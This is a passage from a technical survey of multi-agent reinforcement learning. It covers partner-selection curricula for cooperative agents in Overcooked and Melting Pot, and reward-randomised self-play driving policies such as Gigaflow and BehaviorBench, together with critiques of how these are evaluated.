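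The benchmark's scale can also be misleading. In the game Coins, the random agent did so badly that every trained agent seemed to do well by comparison, although none had learned to cooperate.

The Melting Pot contest, to which researchers submitted their own agents, scored each entry relative to earlier agents: 1 if it matched the best of them and 0 if it matched the worst (*Beyond the high score*, 2025). If the earlier agents earned between 5 and 10 in a scenario where 100 was possible, an entry that earned 15 would score 2 despite missing most of the available reward. A score above 1 is therefore evidence of progress, but not evidence that the entry's response was close to the best one.

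*Beyond the high score* describes scenarios by the cooperative abilities they demand and uses the contest results to estimate each entry's ability profile, instead of relying on average scores.

### How often to meet each partner

Later work substantially improved on the 2022 cooking results. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) examines how often an agent should train with each partner in a pool. Most methods choose partners with equal probability, which favours a policy that does well on average even if it fails with a few partners.

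Their partners had random social preferences. For two cooks, the formula reduces to

own reward + b × partner's reward,

where b ranges from −0.2, which is slightly spiteful, to 1.2. Another random number sets how heavily the partner counts negative rewards. Both cooks normally receive 20 points for each soup, in which case different positive values of b would only rescale the reward. When training the partners, Villin and colleagues therefore gave the 20 points only to the cook who delivered the soup, and 1 point for putting a tomato in the pot. The partners learned in small groups, so that each group could form its own conventions.

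A new agent then trained with partners drawn from this pool. At first, each partner was equally likely to be drawn. The program measured the agent's return with each partner and shifted probability towards those with whom its return was lowest. Villin and colleagues call this "maximin utility". A second version, "minimax regret", shifted probability towards the partners with whom the agent's return fell furthest below that of the best response.

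The comparison agents trained with an even mix of the same partners, with copies of themselves (self-play), or with their own past versions (fictitious play). The table gives average returns over two kitchens and three training runs, with the worst scenario's return in brackets. The new partners came from repeating the same process with a different seed, and the Melting Pot bots came from a different process.

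| Training method | Training partners | New partners | Melting Pot bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin utility | 267 (225) | 196 (66) | 274 (225) |
| Minimax regret | 232 (144) | 172 (65) | 207 (149) |
| Even mix | 210 (97) | 151 (34) | 172 (106) |
| Fictitious play | 130 (0) | 152 (17) | 122 (41) |
| Self-play | 125 (16) | 117 (7) | 101 (29) |

The best of the 2022 agents averaged 102 with the Melting Pot bots, about the same as self-play here. It had trained for 25 times as many steps, though in a slightly different setting.

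With the Melting Pot bots, training with the varied pool raised the average from 101 to 172, and changing how often each partner appeared raised it further to 274. In these kitchens, how often each partner appeared therefore mattered at least as much as having a varied pool.

The second gain may come from faster learning rather than robustness. Maximin utility also had the higher average with the training partners, 267 to 210, even though the even mix optimises that average directly. The even-mix agent had therefore not finished learning. Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing probabilities acted as a curriculum.

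Both agents also earned about 27% less with new partners than with their training partners. The new partners were not obviously harder, since self-play earned only slightly less with them and fictitious play earned more. Choosing partners by difficulty raised returns with both training and new partners but did not reduce the drop with new ones. The worst-case return fell most, from 225 to 66.

Villin and colleagues do prove a guarantee for new partners. If each new partner's action probabilities are within ε of a training partner's, the worst-case return falls by less than

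½ × ε × (number of steps)² × (largest reward).

In the paper's three-round prisoner's dilemma, with ε = 0.5 and a largest reward of 5, the bound allows the return to fall by 11.25. The agent's worst-case return with its training partners was 3, so the guarantee is not useful here. The bound also grows with the square of an episode's length, which makes it weaker for long games such as cooking.

That game shows a danger of focusing on the hardest partners. The maximin agent's hardest partner always defected, so the agent mostly learned to defect and hardly ever practised with cooperators. It averaged 8.3 points with new partners, slightly more than the 8.1 averaged by an agent trained with an even mix of partners. But in its worst scenario it earned 9 points less than the best response would have, which is exactly what two copies of an agent lose by defecting for three rounds instead of cooperating.

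*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) also favours difficult partners, but uses earlier versions of the agent itself. It also varies the kitchen across 6,000 generated layouts, and picks the combinations of partner and kitchen with the lowest returns. In five new kitchens, its agent worked better with a model of human play than agents from three other methods did. Because the methods also chose kitchens differently, the comparison does not isolate the effect of choosing partners.

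In both studies, selecting by low return usually worked better than selecting by regret. In principle, selecting by regret avoids partners with whom no policy could do well. But it requires an estimate of the best response to every partner, and Villin and colleagues suspect that their estimates were too rough.

An agent can also use its experience with past partners to adapt to new ones. In *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) store records of how teammates and opponents behaved. When the agent meets a new teammate or opponent, it retrieves relevant records, and a second network uses them to adjust the policy's parameters. They report that this works better than earlier methods when partners are unfamiliar, in Overcooked, Melting Pot and a combat game.

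### Seeds, checkpoints, preferences and scripts

These experiments obtain varied partners from four main sources, and each leaves something out.

| Source of variety | What differs between partners | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random seeds | Conventions | Habits that every run learns, such as making only onion soup |
| Earlier checkpoints | Skill | Different goals |
| Random preferences | Goals | Preferences that the chosen rewards cannot express |
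| Written rules | Responses to what others do | Rules that the designer did not think of |

Training with random preferences helped most where a partner's goal changed the agent's best response. With a scripted partner that used only tomatoes, it raised the reward from 23 to 278. In Coordination Ring, which has no tomatoes, the method did no better than competing methods when paired with people. In football, it performed about as well as fictitious co-play, which relies on different random seeds and training checkpoints to vary the partners.

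Biased partners also worked best when combined with partners from other sources. When Yu and colleagues removed the partners that had learned from the game's own reward, the agent did worse in Counter Circuit, the most complex of the three onion-only kitchens. It also did worse in Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring when they kept all 36 biased partners instead of selecting 18. Extra preference vectors can therefore do harm if they mostly repeat the same behaviour, because the agent spends more of its training on it.

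This matters for preference sampling as done in Wolfpack, where a single network plays the partner at every preference weight. One training run can then supply any number of partners, but they all share that network's tendencies. Yu and colleagues and Villin and colleagues instead gave each partner its own network. To measure what separate networks add, researchers could train one agent with a single weight-conditioned partner that switches between 18 preference vectors, and another with 18 separately trained partners, one for each vector. If shared tendencies are a serious problem, the second agent should do better with people and with Melting Pot's bots.

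## What has self-play driving shown about randomised preferences at scale?

In Wolfpack, one network played a wolf's partner at every preference weight. Self-play driving extends this design to whole streets, where a single network drives every vehicle and the training program draws each vehicle's preferences separately.

The largest published example is Gigaflow, a simulator and training system from Apple. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues used it to train a driving policy without any recordings of human drivers (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, ICML 2025).

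### One network for every driver

Gigaflow runs 38,400 simulated worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. Training covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took just under ten days on eight graphics processors. Lorries, cars, cyclists and pedestrians all share one policy network with 3 million parameters, which receives each road user's size, goals and reward settings as inputs.

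At the start of every episode, the program draws ten reward settings for each road user, with all values in a range equally likely:

| Setting | Range |
|---|---|
| Penalty for a collision (plus 0.1 for each m/s of speed) | 0 to 3 |
| Penalty for leaving the road | 0 to 3 |
| Penalty for crossing a stop line at a red light | 0 to 1 |
| Penalty for harsh acceleration or jerk | 0 to 0.1 |
| Weight on following the lane's direction | 0.00025 to 0.025 |
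| Extra weight on this at higher speeds | 0 to 1 |
| Weight on keeping to the middle of the lane | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Penalty for reversing | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Preferred position in the lane | up to 0.5 m either side of the middle |
| Distance at which a goal counts as reached | 2 to 12 m |

The settings are sampled independently for each episode, but they do not add up to 1 as the earlier preference vectors did. Reaching a waypoint earns a reward of 1, so some settings in the table produce reckless drivers. For about a sixth of all drivers, the penalty for a collision at 18 km/h is smaller than the reward for one waypoint. A few drivers give so little weight to the lane's direction that they will drive against the traffic.

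The scale of training matters because ten settings allow many combinations. Suppose a user wants a very careful driver, with five particular settings in the top tenth of their ranges. One driver in 100,000 meets this description. A run of 80,000 episodes, as in Wolfpack, would give each agent such settings less than once on average. Gigaflow's trillion training steps contain at least 830 million drives, so about 8,300 of them would have such a driver.

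Each driver sees the positions, speeds and sizes of up to 20 neighbours, but not their goals or reward settings. The network has no memory, so it can use only the current scene and cannot build up a belief about a neighbour over several moves, the way the hunter did by counting its partner's approaches. It can detect a car on the wrong side of the road immediately, but a driver who intends to ignore a red light may look normal until it fails to brake.

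### Unfamiliar roads and drivers

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on three benchmarks without further training. CARLA simulates artificial towns, while nuPlan and Waymax start from recordings of real traffic. In the last two, most of the other cars use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the car ahead.

| Benchmark | Other road users | Gigaflow's score | Best earlier system |
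|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, three sets of routes | Rule-based cars and scripted events, such as a pedestrian running into the road | 93, 99 and 92 | 90, 92 and 83 |
| nuPlan | IDM cars that follow their lane, and replayed pedestrians | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | IDM cars that follow recorded paths | 99.2 | 94.3 (estimated) |

These tests use held-out partners, because neither the rule-based cars nor IDM were part of training. In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged it to be at fault in only five. In the others, either an IDM car did something the policy could not avoid, such as swerving into it, or the scenario began with a collision already in progress, typically with a pedestrian.

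The results are weaker evidence about human partners. In these versions of nuPlan and Waymax, the recordings supply the other cars' starting positions or paths and IDM controls their speed, although the paper's abstract describes testing "amidst human drivers". The CARLA roads were not entirely new to the policy, because Gigaflow trained it on stretched, sheared and mirrored versions of CARLA maps.

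The nuPlan test also requires little interaction. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) shows that a rule-based planner called PDM scores 92.1 on it, even though PDM cannot change lanes. PDM evaluates 15 ways of following its lane at different speeds and picks the best. Gigaflow leads PDM by less than two points, which does not prove that Gigaflow negotiates well with other drivers.

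In a set of small experiments, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues changed only the behaviour of one scripted neighbour, which gives better evidence that the policy adapts. The Gigaflow car turned left if an oncoming car gave way, and waited if it did not. It overtook a car that stopped in front of it and avoided one that cut in. The Wolfpack heatmap lacked this kind of comparison. However, the Gigaflow paper gives only examples, without success rates. The car was also reacting to visible movements, so it did not need to infer its neighbour's preferences.

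In a different kind of test, Gigaflow's policy drove an average of 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues filled each world with 50 vehicles driven by the same network and gave them all the same cautious reward settings. They also removed noise from the vehicles' movements and had the policy make decisions more often. Like the first Wolfpack test, this measures how well copies of a policy interact when their preferences match.

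### Were the random rewards responsible?

Gigaflow's success does not by itself show that random reward settings made the policy robust, because training also varied the traffic lights and the vehicles' sizes, engines and steering. Up to 5% of drivers occasionally could not see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply for no reason. These drivers received no information about their own faults, so their reward settings could not explain their behaviour.

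Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained versions of the policy without reward conditioning and without reward randomisation, each using about 30% of the full computing budget. They compared the combined error on nuPlan, Waymax and one of the CARLA benchmarks. They present the results only in a bar chart, without discussing them or stating how many training runs each bar represents.

Even a large difference in this comparison would have more than one explanation. Fixed rewards give the policy less varied partners to practise with, and they also prevent users from choosing a driving style after training. This choice matters because the benchmarks reward different styles. For example, CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting a vehicle, while nuPlan's score doesn't include red-light violations.

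Drawing the settings at random but hiding them from the network would not separate these explanations, because the network cannot act on reward settings it does not receive, so the drivers would lose their different styles. To isolate the effect of varied partners, researchers could fix the tested car's settings and train it among traffic with either fixed or random settings. Testing whether it matters that each driver's settings are drawn independently would require another run, in which all the drivers in a world share one random draw.

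### A plain self-play policy among other drivers

BehaviorBench (Distelzweig et al., 2026) measures how much a driving policy depends on its training partners. It uses 1,000 highly interactive scenarios, such as merges and blocked lanes, and 1,000 random ones. A drive scores zero if the tested car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise, the score depends on how well the car follows the lane (50%), keeps to the middle (30%) and avoids harsh movements (20%).

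The main learned policy was trained by self-play with a fixed reward for reaching goals, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The table compares it with PDM in the interactive scenarios. SMART is a network that imitates human drivers. "Replayed" traffic repeats recorded human driving without reacting to the tested car.

| Surrounding traffic | Self-play: score | Self-play: at-fault collisions | Self-play: goals reached | PDM: score | PDM: at-fault collisions |
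|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play policy | 59.5 | 0.5% | 96.9% | 29.1 | 0.9% |
| SMART | 48.5 | 4.6% | 81.5% | 30.4 | 1.0% |
| IDM | 46.7 | 4.0% | 80.2% | 24.0 | 1.7% |
| Replayed humans | 38.8 | 21.2% | 63.7% | 20.6 | 3.1% |

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the policy overfits to its training partners. The drop from 59.5 to 46.7 is not enough to establish this, because other planners also do better among copies of the self-play policy. PDM, SMART and a planner based on IDM all scored 5 to 6 points lower with IDM traffic than with self-play traffic, although none of them had trained with either. The self-play policy lost 13 points, but it started from a much higher score, so its loss was 22%, compared with 17% to 27% for the other planners.

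The collision rates are more convincing. Replacing its copies with replayed humans made the self-play policy about 40 times as likely to cause a collision, while the other three planners became two to four times as likely to cause one. Replayed cars cannot brake or swerve, so a policy that counts on others to make room will hit them. Some of PDM's safety comes from reaching far fewer goals, but SMART reached 46% of its goals and still caused collisions in only 8.7% of the replayed scenarios.

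More self-play did not solve the problem. Distelzweig and colleagues tested saved versions of the policy throughout a training run of 10¹¹ steps. The policy's collision rate with copies of itself stayed near zero, while its rate with IDM traffic stayed about ten times as high and did not steadily improve. The gap was even larger for a second policy, which was also rewarded for comfort and lane-keeping. At 0.1 seconds per step, the run equals about 320 years of driving. Gigaflow's training run was 30 times as long, so this experiment does not rule out an improvement at that scale.

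Planning can remove some of the risk without retraining the policy. Distelzweig and colleagues built a hybrid that follows PDM and consults the self-play policy only when all 15 of PDM's options fail. The hybrid then checks the policy's eight best actions by simulating one second ahead. With IDM traffic, at-fault collisions fell from 4.0% to 0.5%, but goals reached also fell, from 80% to 67%. With replayed human driving, the hybrid still caused collisions in 14.6% of scenarios, partly because its simulations assume that other cars keep moving at a constant velocity.

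### Aggressive, normal and cautious traffic

BehaviorBench also contains a reward-conditioned policy modelled on Gigaflow. Each vehicle draws a vector of ten settings at the start of every episode. Nine are the same as Gigaflow's. The tenth replaces the red-light penalty with a limit on how fast a vehicle may be going when it reaches its goal. After training, Distelzweig and colleagues picked three vectors to produce three kinds of driver:

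| Setting | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit at the goal (m/s) | 30 | 20 | 5 |
| Collision penalty | 0.2 | 3 | 3 |
| Penalty for leaving the road | 0.2 | 3 | 3 |
| Penalty for harsh movements | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Weight on the lane's direction | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.025 |

These drivers make useful test partners. In the interactive scenarios, the plain self-play policy scored 58.4 among aggressive drivers, 54.1 among normal ones and 44.3 among cautious ones. It found the aggressive drivers almost as easy as its own copies, probably because its simple reward taught it to drive much as they do. It found the cautious drivers harder than IDM. Changing only the partners' reward settings therefore lowered the policy's score by up to 14 points, which confirms that a partner's preferences can matter a great deal in driving.

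Distelzweig and colleagues' main results do not include the conditioned policy as a planner, so those results cannot show whether conditioning prevents overfitting. They call conditioning a compelling solution based on Gigaflow's results. In a separate experiment, they tested a car driven by the conditioned policy in IDM traffic, but compared only the policy's three styles. The aggressive style had the most collisions and reached the most goals. The cautious style had slightly more collisions than the normal one, which they attribute to its hesitation in dense traffic.

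The missing comparison would need little new work. Distelzweig and colleagues already have an unconditioned policy with nearly the same detailed reward. They could run the conditioned policy at the unconditioned policy's fixed settings and test each among copies of itself, IDM cars and replayed humans. If conditioning helps with unfamiliar traffic, the difference in collisions between familiar and unfamiliar traffic should be smaller for the conditioned policy. A better score with every kind of traffic would show only that the conditioned policy drives better in general.

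### A replication on the streets of Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed Gigaflow's approach and aimed to eventually drive a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They trained two policies on a detailed map of the city, with 32 vehicles in each episode, each with its own random reward settings. One policy used a Transformer, a network that can relate every object in the scene to every other. The other used a simpler design closer to Gigaflow's, with a memory added.

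Both policies scored far below Gigaflow in CARLA. The Transformer scored between 17 and 29 on the three sets of routes, while Gigaflow scored between 92 and 99. In Waymax, with IDM traffic, the Transformer scored 96.4 and had collisions in 2.2% of scenarios, compared with 99.2 and 0.43% for Gigaflow.

Most of the CARLA gap comes from stop-sign and red-light violations and has little to do with unfamiliar partners. Sisask and colleagues treated stop signs as give-way signs, so the policies had no reward for stopping at them. About 84% of the 110 red-light violations they reviewed happened because CARLA and their simulator have different rules for a car that is already crossing when the light changes. In the rest, the car avoided the penalty by driving around the stop line in the oncoming lane. The Transformer's rate of collisions with other vehicles was broadly similar to Gigaflow's.

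Some failures did involve partners. When the policy tried to pass a stopped car and met an oncoming one, both braked and neither moved out of the way. A self-play partner might have reversed or squeezed past, but CARLA's rule-based car waited indefinitely.

The random settings produced varied drivers. In 8% of training collisions, both drivers had collision penalties in the lowest tenth of the range, compared with only 1% of driver pairs. At least one driver had such a low penalty in 49% of collisions, compared with about 19% of pairs. If one driver was careless, the other's penalty made little difference. Either the careful drivers had not learned to keep clear of careless ones, or they could do little to avoid them.

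Some differences in settings did not change behaviour. Drivers with a low penalty for leaving the road left it more often, but raising the penalty above a quarter of its maximum did not reduce the rate further. Three-quarters of the random draws for this setting therefore produced drivers who stayed on the road equally well. Drawing low values more often would create more variety from the same amount of training.

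Sisask and colleagues also found that training with random rewards did not teach the policy to follow right of way at stop lines. In 63 test scenes, two copies of the policy approached a junction, one on the main road and one on a side road with a stop line. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of scenes, whereas a human driving it would expect the other car to wait. Hiding the stop line changed who gave way in only one scene, so the copies had learned to settle priority from something other than the line.

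### When conditioning lowered the score

In a third study from 2026, a conditioned policy did worse than an unconditioned one. Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) trained several policies for 1.5 billion steps each in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*. The conditioned policy, a Gigaflow-style one, received random weights for reaching goals, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It reached its goal without a collision in 94.7% of cases, compared with 99.3% for ordinary self-play. Its goal rate alone was 96.6%, compared with 99.6%.

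Marvi and colleagues call this loss a "diversity tax" and argue that a network that must serve incompatible preferences becomes worse at ordinary driving. This fits the small losses that tunable agents showed in Wolfpack and in Källström and Heintz's games. But Marvi and colleagues' training run was more than 600 times shorter than Gigaflow's, and a conditioned network has more behaviours to learn in the same number of steps. Longer runs would show whether the loss is permanent or the policy needed more training.

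The comparison also does not measure how well the policies perform with unfamiliar partners, because the same policy controlled all 32 vehicles in each test. In BehaviorBench, a plain self-play policy also did very well when it controlled every vehicle, but much worse with other traffic.

Marvi and colleagues' own method varies the partners by giving half the drivers in each episode an extra reward for making their three nearest neighbours more uncertain. The other half earn only the ordinary driving reward. The program measures a driver's uncertainty by running its network five times with random parts switched off and calculating how much the outputs differ. As drivers learn to handle one confusing situation, those with the extra reward have to find another to keep earning it.

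This is also a form of random preferences, but the weights on ordinary driving stay fixed and every tested driver takes the neutral role. Among copies of itself, the policy reached its goal without a collision in 99.4% of cases, barely above ordinary self-play. Among replayed traffic on nuPlan's roads, it scored 99.1% and ordinary self-play scored 98.0%. The collision rates were almost the same, at 9.5% and 9.6%, so the gain came from reaching more goals. These percentages cannot all use the same denominator, because 99.1% of drives cannot be free of collisions if 9.5% have one, so only comparisons within the same measure are safe.

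The table sets the four reward-conditioned policies side by side.

| Policy | Random settings per driver | Training steps | Drivers around the tested car | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | 10 | 1 trillion | Mostly rule-based | Beat earlier systems on three benchmarks |
| Distelzweig and colleagues | 10 | 100 billion | IDM | Three distinct styles, not compared with an unconditioned policy |
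| Sisask and colleagues | 8 | About 18 billion (Transformer) or 200 billion | Rule-based | Varied drivers, but scores below Gigaflow's |
| Marvi and colleagues | 3 | 1.5 billion | Copies of the same policy | 4.6 points below unconditioned self-play |

Gigaflow's policy and value networks are also larger, with 6 million parameters in total, about ten times as many as the networks in Tartu and BehaviorBench. Sisask and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that larger networks made little difference, but they did not train any of them for as long as Gigaflow's were trained. The policies differ in too many ways to tell from their scores how much the random settings contributed.

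### Bringing in other kinds of driver

TerraZero, another self-play driving project from 2026, combines random rewards with rule-based road users that the policy's own network does not control. This addresses the weakness that BehaviorBench exposed, because the policy trains with drivers that do not share its habits. But a good result could come from either the random rewards or the rule-based drivers. Separating their effects would require four training runs, one for each combination of the two being present or absent. The test would also need a different type of driver, since the policy would already have trained with rule-based ones.

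Human data can supply driving conventions that reward weights don't specify. None of Gigaflow's ten settings determines who should go first at a junction without traffic lights, so copies of the policy can settle on any rule that avoids crashes. *Human-Like Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play and a Pinch of Human Data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) anchors self-play with 30 minutes of human driving data. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general rule for deciding whether a car has given way, so they see combining self-play with human data as a way to teach their policies to do it.

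Gigaflow learned to drive through self-play, without human driving data. It scored 0.62 in a Waymo test of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. The best system trained on human recordings scored 0.66, and the recordings themselves scored 0.72. Gigaflow's result is impressive, but the score combines speeds, distances and collisions across many scenes, so a policy could score well and still give way to the wrong car at a junction.
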